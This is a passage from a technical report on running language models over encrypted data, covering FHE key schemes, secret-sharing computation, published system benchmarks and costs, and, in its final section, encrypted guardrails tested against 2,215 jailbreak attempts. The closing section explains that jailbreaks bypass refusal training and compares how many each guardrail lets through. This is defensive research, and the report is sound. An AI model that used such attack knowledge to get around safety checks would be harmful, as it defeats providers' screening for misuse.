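The last term needs the product st. The owner of a single key s could prepare an evaluation key containing s², but here neither party knows both s and t. In *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, Chen, Dai and colleagues solve this by having the server combine one party's evaluation key with the other's public key. The number of key switches per multiplication grows with the square of the number of keys, which is manageable for two parties.

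The developer applies its key to the encrypted result and sends this partial decryption to the hospital, which completes the decryption with its own key. Only the hospital sees the answer. Both can be offline during the main computation, and the work of decrypting doesn't depend on the size of the model. The developer still needs a small machine it trusts to be available for every answer. If the hospital picks each token itself, the developer has to help decrypt once per token.

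In threshold FHE, the parties create one public key together, each keep only a share of the secret key, and later cooperate to decrypt. *Multiparty computation with low communication, computation and interaction via threshold FHE* (Asharov, Jain and colleagues, 2012) describes such a scheme. All the ciphertexts are under a single key, so the server avoids the extra terms of multi-key FHE. But the developer and the hospital have to be online together to create the key before either can encrypt anything. If the developer sets up a separate key with each customer, it also needs a separate encrypted copy of the weights for each one, whereas with multi-key FHE one copy can serve them all.

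| Keys | Who can decrypt the weights | Who can decrypt the prompt | Who must be online |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | the key holder | the key holder | the key holder, for each answer |
| Multi-key | the developer | the hospital | both, for each answer |
| Threshold | both together | both together | both, to create the key and for each answer |

The table applies to a server that runs the right computation. Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) point out in *SONNI* that a dishonest server working with the customer can pass off encrypted weights as an encrypted answer. The developer can't see what it is helping to decrypt, so it would give away its own model without noticing.

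Their remedy is to test the server on every request. The developer puts secret test inputs in some of the slots in the hospital's ciphertext and shuffles the slots so that the server can't tell tests from data. The developer helps decrypt the answer only if the test results are right. For a model with 32,000 parameters, Sperling and Kulkarni calculate a 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸ chance that the protection fails, with the tests taking up 0.2% of the slots. Their design doesn't use bootstrapping, which a language model would need.

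The published systems that encrypt both the model and its input are tiny compared with language models. Chen and colleagues ran a network with one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers on images of handwritten digits, with the model and the image under different keys, in about 1.8 seconds. The hospital's 8-billion-parameter model is 250,000 times the size of the one Sperling and Kulkarni used. Bae and colleagues' results suggest that the extra arithmetic isn't prohibitive in itself, but nobody appears to have shown a complete system of that size that encrypts both.

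### Why the developer can't just go offline

Van Dijk and Juels showed in *On the Impossibility of Cryptography Alone for Privacy-Preserving Cloud Computing* (2010) that if the operator might be working with a customer, cryptography can't in general allow the developer to upload the encrypted weights and leave the hospital to decrypt its own answers. That arrangement would be more convenient because the developer would not be needed after the upload.

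Van Dijk and Juels consider clients that leave data with a single cloud server and then go offline. FHE is enough if each client's data produces a result only for that client, as in a program that prepares a tax return. But some servers combine several clients' data, as a social network does, and each client wants to control who learns what from its data. They prove that no purely cryptographic scheme can enforce this control for every possible function.

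They argue by contradiction. Suppose such a scheme existed, and take any program g.

1. The owner of g encrypts the program's code as its data. It attaches a policy that permits only one use, which is to run the code on an input x and release the result to a particular key holder.
2. Someone puts this ciphertext together with the key that decrypts the permitted results.
3. Anyone who has both can run g on any input they like. By the scheme's own guarantee, they learn nothing about g beyond what its outputs show.

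Together, the ciphertext and key would be a perfectly obfuscated copy of g, meaning that people could run it but learn nothing else from it. An earlier theorem shows that no method can obfuscate every program this well, so the scheme can't exist.

In the report's example, g is the developer's model and x is a prompt. An operator that colludes with a hospital has both the encrypted weights and the key that decrypts the answers, the combination in step 2.

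The result rules out a method that works for all programs, but van Dijk and Juels note that special cases are possible, so it doesn't rule out protecting a particular language model this way. It assumes that the owner of the data is offline and that one adversary controls both the server and a decryption key.

López-Alt and colleagues drop the assumption that the owner is offline. In their scheme, the data owners approve each computation afterwards by taking part in the decryption. They also show, with a proof inspired by van Dijk and Juels, that removing this step would again require general obfuscation. This approach therefore requires the developer to take part in every answer, however the system is designed.

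Breuer, Bowen and colleagues reply in *On Obfuscating Compilation for Encrypted Computing* that the theorem doesn't apply to processors that work on encrypted data, because the inputs and outputs are encrypted and the hardware helps. The point about hardware is consistent with van Dijk and Juels, who ruled out only cryptography on its own and suggested tamper-resistant hardware. Encrypting the outputs helps only if the operator can't decrypt them, but an operator with a customer account can decrypt them. Van Dijk and Juels also suggested spreading the data over several providers, which for a model would mean splitting the weights into secret shares.

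Some policies depend on what has happened before. Van Dijk and Juels give the example of a medical database that must never give a researcher enough statistics to identify a patient. A developer that limits how many questions each customer can ask has a similar policy, and needs something trustworthy to count the questions.

### What the returned ciphertext reveals

Even when the provider keeps the weights on its own machine, the encrypted answer can carry information about them. Semantic security protects a message only from people without the key. Because the hospital has the key, the encryption doesn't hide anything from the hospital.

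In the toy scheme from the previous section, the hospital encrypted the number 1 as ((10, 20), 59), and the server multiplied this by 3 to get ((30, 60), 80). If 3 is a secret weight, the hospital can find it just by comparing (10, 20) with (30, 60).

The server can disguise the result by adding a fresh encryption of 0, which it can make with the hospital's public key. For example, adding ((41, 7), 62) gives ((71, 67), 45), which still decrypts to 3 but is no longer an obvious multiple of the original. But the hospital can also work out the noise, which has grown from 2 to 7, close to three times as much.

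A scheme has circuit privacy if the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation except its result. The server usually achieves this by adding enough random noise at the end to hide the noise from the computation. The toy scheme can't tolerate that much noise, since decryption fails once the noise reaches 12, so real systems need a larger modulus. In CKKS the noise is part of the answer, so the server also needs a larger scale to keep the answer accurate.

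Individual weights are much harder to recover from the output of a whole language model than from the result of a single multiplication, but a proof that the prompt is secret does not establish that the weights are too. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) does require that the client learn nothing about the weights beyond what its prescribed output reveals.

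Circuit privacy doesn't protect the weights if the result itself reveals too much about them. In *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025), the client decrypts the product of its input and the server's weights, then continues the computation itself. The client knows its input, so each exact product gives it linear equations in which the weights are the only unknowns. A design that returns such products needs further protection for the weights.

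### What the answers reveal

The answers also contain information about the model, and encryption can't remove it without making the answers useless. *Cerium* excludes model stealing from its security claims for this reason. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* leaves model stealing to a separate defence, such as differential privacy, which adds a calibrated amount of randomness to limit what anyone can infer from the results.

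Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that a model's answers can expose some of its weights. Using only ordinary paid access, they recovered the final weight matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, up to a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the answers. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's vectors and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack recovers one matrix and none of the transformer layers, so it falls far short of copying a model. A customer can also train another model to imitate the answers, which copies some of the behaviour without recovering any weights.

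How much an encrypted system reveals about its model depends on who picks the next token. If the server returns encrypted scores for the whole vocabulary, the hospital sees far more detail than a chat service normally shows. Kanpak and Unat's server picks the token under encryption, so it can return only the text. In either case, the provider can't read the prompts, so it can't check them for signs that someone is trying to copy the model. It can still count the prompts and limit how many each customer sends.

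## Splitting the computation between servers

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) can hide data from the machines that process it without encrypting it under a key. The developer splits each weight into random-looking pieces called secret shares, the hospital does the same with its prompt, and two or three servers under separate control run the model on the shares. The servers must exchange messages throughout the computation, and they can reconstruct the weights and the prompt if they pool their shares.

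### Adding and multiplying shares

Suppose a developer wants to split a weight of 7 between two servers, A and B, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The developer picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 50, and sends it to A, then sends 58 to B, because 50 + 58 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, whatever the weight is, so no amount of computing power could extract the weight from it. Similarly, 33 and 77 are shares of an activation of 9.

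To add the two secrets, each server adds its own shares. A gets 83 and B gets 34, and 83 + 34 is 16 modulo 101. The servers can add secrets, or multiply a secret by a number they both know, without communicating.

Multiplying two secrets is harder, because (50 + 58) × (33 + 77) includes terms such as 50 × 77, and neither server may see both numbers. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, two random numbers a and b and their product c, which someone prepares in advance and shares between the servers. In this example, a is 20, b is 30 and c is 95, which is 600 modulo 101.

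| | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 7 | 50 | 58 |
| Activation x | 9 | 33 | 77 |
| a | 20 | 64 | 57 |
| b | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| c | 95 | 40 | 55 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of w. A gets 87 and B gets 1. They exchange these numbers and add them, which gives w − a = 88.
2. They do the same with x and b. A gets 22 and B gets 58, so x − b = 80.
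3. The product wx equals c + 88b + 80a + 88 × 80. Each server works this out with its own shares of a, b and c, and only A adds the last term. A gets 13,168, which is 38 modulo 101, and B gets 6,287, which is 25.

The results are shares of the right answer, since 38 + 25 = 63 = 7 × 9. The servers use these shares as inputs to the next operation without combining them.

Server A has its own five shares, the messages 1 and 58 from B, and the differences 88 and 80. These show that the weight is 88 more than a, but a could be any number. A weight of 60 would fit equally well, with a = 73. Server B has its own five shares, the messages 87 and 22 from A, and the same two differences, which don't determine the weight either.

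Each triple should be used only once. If the servers reused a = 20 for a weight of 12, they would open the difference 93 and could subtract 88 from it to learn that the two weights differ by 5.

Three servers can multiply without triples. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) splits each number into three shares and gives each server two of them. Multiplying two secrets involves nine products of shares, and for each product at least one server holds both factors. Each server adds up three of the products, adds a random number to hide the total, and sends it to a neighbour. The three random numbers add up to zero, so they don't change the result. A sum of 4,096 products takes no more messages than a single product, because each server can add everything up before sending. But any two servers together hold all three shares, so they could recover the secrets by combining them.

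PUMA represents fractions as 64-bit whole numbers, with 18 bits after the binary point. After each multiplication, the servers remove the extra 18 bits, much as CKKS does when it rescales. Unlike in CKKS, the modulus stays the same size, so the servers can do any number of multiplications without bootstrapping. Each share of a weight is 64 bits, so one set of shares of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, and each PUMA server would hold two sets.

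### Comparisons and other nonlinear steps

A share doesn't reveal whether the secret is large or small. For example, 7 can be split into the shares 50 and 58 or into 3 and 4. To find out whether a secret is below some threshold, the servers must jointly work out whether their shares wrap round when added, which can depend on every digit. *SHAFT* (Kei and Chow, 2025) needs eight rounds of messages to compare two 64-bit numbers, but only one to multiply them.

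Softmax normally starts by finding the largest score, which for 128 scores takes seven comparisons in a row. Including the exponentials and the division, a common method takes 116 rounds. Kei and Chow's method takes 41, however many scores there are. It limits the scores to between −4 and 12 and approaches the right proportions in 16 steps, without finding the largest score.

Oblivious transfer is one of several cryptographic tools for such functions. A sender offers several messages and a receiver takes one. The receiver learns nothing about the others, and the sender doesn't learn which one the receiver took. This lets them multiply a number x, held by the sender, by a secret bit, held by the receiver. The sender picks a random r and offers r and r + x. The receiver takes r if its bit is 0 and r + x if it is 1. Subtracting r from what the receiver took gives the product, so the two now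 hold shares of it. *SecureRouter* (2026) picks one of several models for each prompt and uses oblivious transfer to fetch it without revealing the choice.

A garbled circuit computes a function made of logic gates. One party picks two random keys for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output key under each of the four combinations of input keys, and sends the four encrypted keys in random order. The other party has only one key per input wire, and gets the keys for its own inputs by oblivious transfer. It can therefore decrypt only one of the four encrypted keys for each gate, and can't tell whether that key stands for 0 or 1.

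According to *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), modern protocols combine secret sharing for arithmetic with garbled circuits for nonlinear functions. The circuits are exact but resource-intensive. Kei and Chow cite a system that used garbled circuits to run BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model, and took about 400 seconds for a 30-token input.

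Function secret sharing moves much of the work to a preparation stage. A dealer picks a random mask r for a secret x and splits a function, such as a test of whether x is below 3, into two keys. The servers then reveal only x + r to each other. Each server applies its key to x + r and gets a share of the answer without sending anything else.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) computes each nonlinear function with at most two such steps. One makes all the comparisons, and the other looks up the coefficients of the polynomial for the interval containing x, without revealing the interval. The servers then evaluate the polynomial with triples. Like triples, the keys can be used only once.

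Comparing numbers also helps with very large activations. Fan and colleagues have to cover the whole range of inputs with one polynomial, but Dong and colleagues split the range into pieces. Their version of GELU, a function similar to SiLU that BERT uses, is 0 below −4 and x above 3, with two polynomials of degrees 3 and 6 in between. The servers compute all the pieces and multiply each by a secret 0 or 1, which leaves only the piece that applies to the input. A very large activation takes no more computation than a small one, and the error is never more than about 0.014.

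Nonlinear functions account for much of the traffic between servers. Ma and colleagues found that softmax, GELU and normalisation made up 54% of the online traffic when BERT-base ran on SIGMA, an earlier system based on function secret sharing. Their method reduced that share to 45%. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 baseline in which nonlinear layers took more than 85% of the running time.

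### What happens if the servers collude

MPC guarantees that no permitted group of servers learns anything about the weights or the prompt. A permitted group is any single server in both PUMA, which uses three servers, and SHAFT, which uses two. The hospital receives the shares of the answer and adds them up itself.

Kei and Chow point out that the developer can also go offline after uploading its shares. Van Dijk and Juels's impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because no single server holds the whole encrypted model.

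The guarantee holds only if the servers don't collude. If A tells B that its share is 50, B can add its own share, 58, to recover the weight. They could recover every other weight and the prompt the same way.

Collusion is also hard to detect. The servers can follow the protocol exactly and compare their shares afterwards without the developer or the hospital noticing. Kei and Chow expect large technology firms to run the servers, and argue that the honest-but-curious assumption suits cases where a firm would damage its reputation if caught breaking the rules. The risk to reputation is a weaker deterrent against collusion, which leaves no trace in the protocol's messages. The servers can also collude years later by combining any shares they kept.

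Users of a system with a dealer have to trust the dealer as well as the servers. The dealer in the example never sees the difference 88, but if it told server A that a was 20, A could add the two and get 7. When SIGMA, SHAFT and FuseFSS use a dealer, they depend on three parties not colluding, although they are usually described as two-server systems. The two servers can make the triples themselves using homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer, but this takes more computation and communication.

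If one cloud company runs all the servers, it can read all the shares, so splitting the computation doesn't protect against the company. It still protects against someone who gets into only one server, such as an intruder or an administrator with limited access. This protection depends on whether the company keeps the servers' administrators and passwords separate, which a customer can't easily check.

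Researchers often test their systems under a single operator. Dong and colleagues ran PUMA's three servers on Alibaba Cloud, and Kei and Chow ran both of their servers on one machine. This is a reasonable way to measure speed, but a real service set up this way would hide nothing from its operator.

Two separate companies in the same country may also not be enough, because a court or government agency with power over both could order each to hand over its shares. Placing the servers in different jurisdictions makes this harder, but it usually puts them further apart, which adds delay to each of many rounds of communication. Ma and colleagues project that BERT-base would take 3.4 seconds on a fast local network and 9.9 seconds on a slower one with a 4-millisecond delay. Their figures imply about 1,100 rounds, so each further 10 milliseconds of delay would add about 11 seconds.

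### The hospital as one of the parties

If the hospital takes part in the computation itself, it does not have to rely on other people's servers not to collude. In many systems, the hospital's computer is one party and the provider's server is the other. According to *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025), the client, here the hospital, then learns only the results, and the server learns nothing.

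Most of these systems are hybrids that use FHE for the matrix products and MPC for the nonlinear functions. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the client has the CKKS secret key and the server has the weights. To switch from FHE to MPC, such a server can add a random number r to an encrypted activation x and send the result to the client. The client decrypts x + r, the server keeps −r, and the two numbers are shares of x. After the nonlinear step, the client and server turn the shares back into a fresh ciphertext, so the *FESC* system doesn't need bootstrapping.

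In these systems, the client has to stay online and do part of the work in every layer. The server also holds the weights unencrypted, as in systems that use FHE only on the prompt, so neither approach suits a developer that rents its machines.

### Published systems

All the systems in the table assume honest-but-curious parties. The rows from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Their figures come from Li and colleagues' survey, and the figures in the later rows come from the systems' own papers.

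| System | Parties | Model | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron (2022) | client, server | BERT-base | 475 s | 281 GB |
| PUMA (2023) | three servers | LLaMA-7B | 200 s | 1.8 GB |
| BumbleBee (2023) | client, server | LLaMA-7B | 832 s | 6.8 GB |
| SIGMA (2023) | two servers, dealer | Llama-2-7B | 27 s | 12.4 GB, plus keys |
| BOLT (2024) | client, server | BERT-base | 185 s | 25.7 GB (disputed) |
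| SHAFT (2025) | two servers, dealer | BERT-base | 28.6 s (since corrected) | 10.5 GB (since corrected) |
| FuseFSS (2026) | two servers, dealer | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 s | 160 GB of keys, plus online traffic |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the networks, hardware and input lengths differ. For example, PUMA's 200 seconds is for an 8-token prompt and one new token, while FuseFSS processed 64 tokens. Reported figures for BOLT's traffic also differ. Li and colleagues list 25.7 gigabytes, Kei and Chow list 59.6, and Ma and colleagues measured 58.0 when they ran it.

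Kei and Chow published corrected measurements for SHAFT in December 2025. On a local network, SHAFT was 2.6 to 3.7 times as fast as BumbleBee, down from about five times in the earlier measurements. Its lead over SIGMA grew, and it was 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast with 62–70% less communication.

FuseFSS has the shortest time for a model the size of the one in the hospital example, but its 10.6 seconds covers only the online stage of one pass through the model. For every pass, the dealer must first spend 6.6 seconds generating 160 gigabytes of new keys, which would take about 21 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Ma and colleagues also treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise, so their timings don't show how much time hiding the weights would add.

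PUMA is slower, taking 365 seconds to generate two tokens, but it hides both the weights and the prompt from each server. Dong and colleagues report that it generated exactly the same tokens as the ordinary model.

Li and colleagues warn that most studies test only classification, where small errors rarely change the highest-scoring category. Errors can do more damage when a model writes text. In one of their examples, a model answered "What is the largest animal?" with a string of repeated fragments.

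The hybrid system in *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) sends 21 times less data than BOLT and half as much as BumbleBee. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, which protects against malicious parties, and found its online speed on BERT and GPT-2 comparable to that of BOLT, BumbleBee and SHAFT.

The work attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, so Zhu and colleagues handled longer texts with Mamba-2, a type of model that doesn't need attention. A 12-layer version processed 2,048 tokens in 77 minutes on one graphics processor.

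### When MPC suits better than FHE

If only one cloud company is available, FHE is the better choice, because its protection doesn't depend on a second organisation. It also suits a hospital with a slow or unreliable connection, because the hospital can send its encrypted prompt and wait for the answer. Yu and colleagues chose FHE because MPC and hybrid systems need either heavy communication or a third party that doesn't collude, and they also give the client more work. For BERT-base, Li and colleagues list 0.16 gigabytes of traffic for an FHE-only system, less than for any MPC system in their survey.

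A hybrid may suit the same provider better if its customers have fast connections and can stay online. It avoids bootstrapping and can use comparisons to handle large activations.

MPC between servers is the better option when the weights must also be secret and independent organisations are willing to run the servers. Neither the developer nor the hospital holds a key that could expose the other's data. The developer can upload one set of shares for all its customers and go offline, whereas with multi-key FHE it has to help decrypt every answer.

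The developer and the hospital could also run the servers themselves, with a third party as dealer, an option Dong and colleagues mention. Each would then control one of the shares needed to reveal its own secret, and would have to worry only about the dealer colluding with the other side. But each would need a machine that can store a full-sized share of the model and do its part of every computation, and avoiding that is much of the reason to rent a cloud machine.

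## What it costs to run a language model this way

A language model with 8 billion parameters can now generate about two tokens a second under FHE. Only a year earlier, *EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) used graphics processors to run GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. FHE also requires the server to store large keys for its users, and it prevents the provider from seeing what people use its model for.

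None of the systems in this section hides the weights from the server, so these are the costs of protecting the prompt alone.

### Bel-0

The fastest of these systems is Bel-0, which the Belgian-American company Belfort released as a research preview on 30 November 2026. It runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on eight NVIDIA B200 graphics processors. Belfort's chief executive, De Poorter (2026), writes in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that the system starts answering within five seconds and then generates about two tokens per second. De Poorter says this is more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes, but doesn't name them. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a speed of 1.7 tokens per second.

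In Belfort's preview, a prompt can have at most 128 tokens, roughly 100 English words, and the prompt and answer together at most 513. The encrypted KV cache grows with every token and has to stay in the graphics processors' memory, so Belfort capped the length to keep the cache compact. To allow longer texts, it would have to split the prompt and the cache over several ciphertexts, adapt attention to work across them, and retune the precision of the encrypted calculations. Users can't ask follow-up questions, because the earlier exchange would have to be part of the new prompt. The preview handles only one request at a time.

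All users of Belfort's preview share one secret key, and the company has published the seed from which it generates the key, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it. Belfort's server receives all the ciphertexts, so the company could read every prompt and answer. This contradicts the promise in De Poorter's announcement that "only the user holds the key to read the answer" and that neither Belfort nor the cloud provider can see it.

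The announcement doesn't mention the shared key, although it tells people to use the preview only with test data. On the chat page, Belfort tells visitors that "only you can read the answer" and invites them to try a sensitive question, for example about lab results or family history, but it also asks them not to submit real sensitive data.

Belfort chose a shared key to keep the preview simple. The server needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for each secret key, so with one secret key it has to store only one set. Testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, and Belfort plans to give each user or organisation a separate key in future releases. The speed figures should be the same with private keys, because the server does the same arithmetic whoever knows the key. But the public preview doesn't yet offer the privacy that would justify using such a slow model.

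### Where the time goes

A server running a language model on encrypted data can spend almost half its time preparing the model's weights for multiplication. Before it can multiply a ciphertext by known weights, it has to encode the weights as polynomials. Fan and colleagues adapted THOR, a system designed for BERT, to Llama-3-8B as a baseline for Themis. In one layer, the server spent 28 of about 59 seconds preparing weights and less than 4 seconds multiplying by them.

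The server encoded the weights again on every run, even though they never change, because storing them in encoded form would take more than 200 gigabytes per layer. The adapted layout split each layer's weights into 425,984 encoded pieces, many of them copies of the same weights, and each piece fitted only one place in the input. With N = 65,536, one piece takes up at least half a megabyte.

Fan and colleagues designed Themis to let the server use one encoded diagonal of a weight matrix with several input ciphertexts. In the first layer, this reduced the time to prepare weights from 30.3 seconds to 1.1. They also rearranged attention so that the scores come out in the order softmax needs, and softmax's results in the order the next matrix product needs. Multiplying the queries by the keys took 0.34 seconds instead of 9.88.

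With the same weights and encryption parameters on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, Themis took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt, and the adapted THOR took 1,651.9 seconds. But THOR's designers built it for a much narrower model, and Fan and colleagues adapted it themselves. The 4.5-fold difference is therefore good evidence that the layout matters, but weaker evidence that Themis is faster than other current systems.

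The 366.4 seconds covers only the 32 transformer layers. It doesn't include encrypting the prompt on the hospital's computer, or generating any text.

Yu and colleagues' Cachemir generates text using an encrypted KV cache. On an ordinary processor, the cache alone made each layer 28 times as fast as with MOAI's method and 39 times as fast as with THOR's. Cachemir's new layout and placement of bootstraps raised these figures to 49 and 67. Yu and colleagues estimated the times for MOAI and THOR by counting the operations each would need and multiplying by the average time per operation, rather than running them in full.

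On one NVIDIA A100, a Cachemir layer takes about 3.0 seconds, or 1.61 minutes per token for the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B. Bootstrapping takes 1.8 of those 3.0 seconds, a much larger share than in Themis, where it takes 2.3 of the 11.1 seconds per layer. This is probably partly because a bootstrap takes as long for one token as for a ciphertext full of tokens.

Yu and colleagues estimated the 1.61 minutes for a complete run by timing the parts of the model separately and adding up the times. The estimate may be too low. The encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes and their A100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so a complete run might spend a lot of time moving weights in and out.

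### Changing the model to suit the encryption

Themis and Cachemir are designed to run an existing model efficiently. Developers can also change the model so that it needs less encrypted computation.

In *FIONA*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced many of a model's weights with 1, 0 or −1, multiplied by a common factor. The server can then add each ciphertext to the total, skip it or subtract it, and apply the common factor once at the end. In their test, a weighted sum of 64 ciphertexts took 14.16 milliseconds with ordinary weights and 0.96 milliseconds with the simplified ones. The speedup matters because multiplying by known weights took between 51% and 68% of the running time in the four published systems they examined.

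One multiplication usually applies a whole group of weights to a ciphertext, and the server can skip it only if every weight in the group has the same value. When Peng and colleagues rounded the weights of a small image model one by one, only 4% of the groups met this condition, and accuracy fell from 87.5% to 82.4%. Fiona instead trains the model to give the weights within each group the same value, and leaves the weights unrounded in groups where rounding would do the most harm. The simplified weights also tend to produce a narrower range of activations, which allows lower-degree polynomials and reduces the number of bootstraps.

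Fiona made encrypted inference 2.38 times as fast for VGG11 and 1.68 times as fast for ViT, both image models, and 1.84 times as fast for BERT. Accuracy fell by less than 1%. The loss could be somewhat larger on new data, because Peng and colleagues chose the polynomials partly by checking them on the same data they used to report accuracy. All three models were doing classification, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for a model that writes text, where one wrong token affects all the later ones.

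FESC, the hybrid of FHE and MPC by Zhu and colleagues, makes a bigger change by removing attention altogether. Its Mamba-2 model keeps a running state, which it updates for each token by multiplying by one number and adding another. Doing this 2,048 times in a row would use far more levels than a ciphertext has, but the server can combine the updates before applying them. For example, "multiply by 2 and add 1" followed by "multiply by 3 and add 4" is the same as "multiply by 6 and add 7". The server combines neighbouring updates in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so the longest chain of multiplications grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

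The 2,048-token run needed 32.7 gigabytes of memory and took 77 minutes on one A100, or 36 minutes on four. The text is 16 times as long as a Bel-0 prompt, but the model has only 12 layers, and the hospital would get a prediction about the document instead of a written answer.

All these designs took a lot of specialist work. Google's compiler HEIR is meant to reduce that work by converting an ordinary program into one that runs on encrypted data. It can also convert already-trained models. Kun mentions four examples in Google's August 2026 update on the project and describes them as small but nontrivial. They are useful for judging whether a hospital could encrypt a simple classifier without hiring cryptographers, but not for estimating the cost of running a language model on encrypted data.

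De Poorter writes that Belfort will also release Bel-1, a model designed for encrypted computing from the start, in 2027. The company plans for Bel-1 to have 27 billion parameters and its successor, Bel-2, to have 70 billion.

### Which figures can be compared

| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B, generating text | eight B200s | 0.5–0.6 seconds per token |
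| Themis | Llama-3-8B, reading a 128-token prompt | one H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B, generating text | one A100 | 1.61 minutes per token (estimated) |
| FESC | 12-layer Mamba-2, reading 2,048 tokens | one A100 and the client's computer | 77.3 minutes |

Very few of these figures can be compared directly. Themis processes all the tokens of a prompt together, whereas Cachemir must finish each new token before starting the next. Themis's average of 2.9 seconds per token (366.4 seconds divided by 128) therefore doesn't mean that it is more than 30 times as fast as Cachemir.

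Bel-0 and Cachemir are easier to compare, since both generate text with models of the same size. Bel-0 is at least 160 times as fast, but it runs on eight processors that are newer than Cachemir's single one, so it is hard to tell how much of the speedup comes from better software.

For similar reasons, Fan and colleagues decline to calculate speed-ups between papers. One system on their list ran Llama-2-7B on 128 encrypted tokens in 85 seconds, less than a quarter of Themis's time, but it used eight graphics processors, and the encrypted tokens came at the end of a 4,096-token input that was otherwise public.

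Multiplying the reported speed-ups together would also be a mistake. For instance, Fiona saves time on multiplying by known weights, but Themis already makes that step much faster, so using both would probably give less than the product of the two gains.

### What the hospital would pay

Suppose the hospital wants a 100-token answer, which is a short paragraph. With Bel-0, it would wait up to 5 seconds for the answer to start. At 1.7 tokens per second, the answer would take another 59 seconds, or about 64 seconds in total. At De Poorter's two tokens per second, the total would be 55 seconds.

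At 1.61 minutes per token, Cachemir would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes to generate a 100-token answer. The actual time would probably be longer, because Yu and colleagues' estimate spreads the time for reading a 64-token prompt over an answer of about 450 tokens rather than 100. Themis would take just over 6 minutes to read a 128-token prompt, and Fan and colleagues give no figure for generating the answer.

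A minute is acceptable for many hospital tasks, such as sorting referral letters overnight. Belfort recommends Bel-0 for such work, including classifying documents and extracting fields. The 128-token limit is a more serious problem because a patient's notes often run to several pages.

Bel-0 handles one request at a time, so the wait also gets much longer when many people use it. It could produce about 1,350 such answers in a day, and if 1,000 users each sent a question at the same moment, the last one would wait almost 18 hours. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about 3.6 cents for a 100-token answer. It plans to offer shared use in 2027.

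Network traffic is low. Belfort gives a figure of about 1.4 megabytes for a 100-token answer, whereas the MPC systems that run models of this size exchange gigabytes.

The evaluation keys are a bigger burden. If 1,000 users each had their own secret key, the server would have to store 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for each user, or 45 terabytes in total. Each user would also have to upload their keys once, which takes 6 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and an hour at 100 megabits per second.

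The hospital could reduce the storage to 45 gigabytes by using one key for the whole organisation. But if every member of staff had a copy of the key, any of them could decrypt a colleague's prompts. The hospital could instead keep the key on one internal machine that encrypts and decrypts for everyone, but then it would have to protect that machine very carefully. A single key also lets the server pack several prompts into one ciphertext, which it can't simply do with prompts encrypted under different keys.

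The hospital could run Llama 3.1 8B much more cheaply on its own computer without encryption, because the weights are public and take up only 16 gigabytes. De Poorter says that Belfort aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029, which suggests that it isn't cheaper now. Encryption makes more sense when the hospital can't get the weights or when the model is too large for its machines. Nobody has yet published a working encrypted system for models as capable as the best commercial ones.

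### Screening prompts the provider can't read

Providers normally check prompts and answers for misuse. They can block a request for help with a weapon, for example, and suspend the account that sent it. Under FHE, the server handles only ciphertexts, so the provider can't block requests or suspend accounts based on what users write.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and because this training is part of the weights, it still works under encryption. But people can often get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer a question it would normally refuse. Many providers therefore add a guardrail, a separate check on whether to let a request through.

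Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, showed that a server can run such a check under encryption. The server computes an encrypted number g, which is close to 1 if the prompt seems safe and close to 0 if it doesn't. For each token of the answer, it then returns

g · Y + (1 − g) · R,

where Y stands for the model's token and R for the corresponding token of a standard refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." Both are lists with a 1 in the position of the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The user gets either the answer or the refusal, and the server doesn't learn which.

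CKKS arithmetic is approximate, so g is never exactly 0. If g is 0.01 and the vocabulary has four tokens, with the model's token first and the refusal's token last, the user would decrypt (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99) and could tell from the 0.01 which token the server had tried to withhold. Min and colleagues therefore have the server add random noise whenever g is small. The user might then see (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94), where the refusal is still clear but the noise hides the 0.01.

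Three existing guardrails were tested with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,215 jailbreak attempts from six families of attack. Llama Guard is a second language model that reads the prompt. JBShield checks the main model's activations for patterns. GradSafe calculates how the main model's weights would have to change to make it comply with the request, and compares this with the changes for known unsafe prompts.

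| Guardrail | Attacks it let through | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts it refused | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 11.0% | none | none |
| Llama Guard | 38.7% | 7.1% | 33 of 1,805 | 140 GiB |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 11.0% | 1 of 1,805 | 5 GiB |
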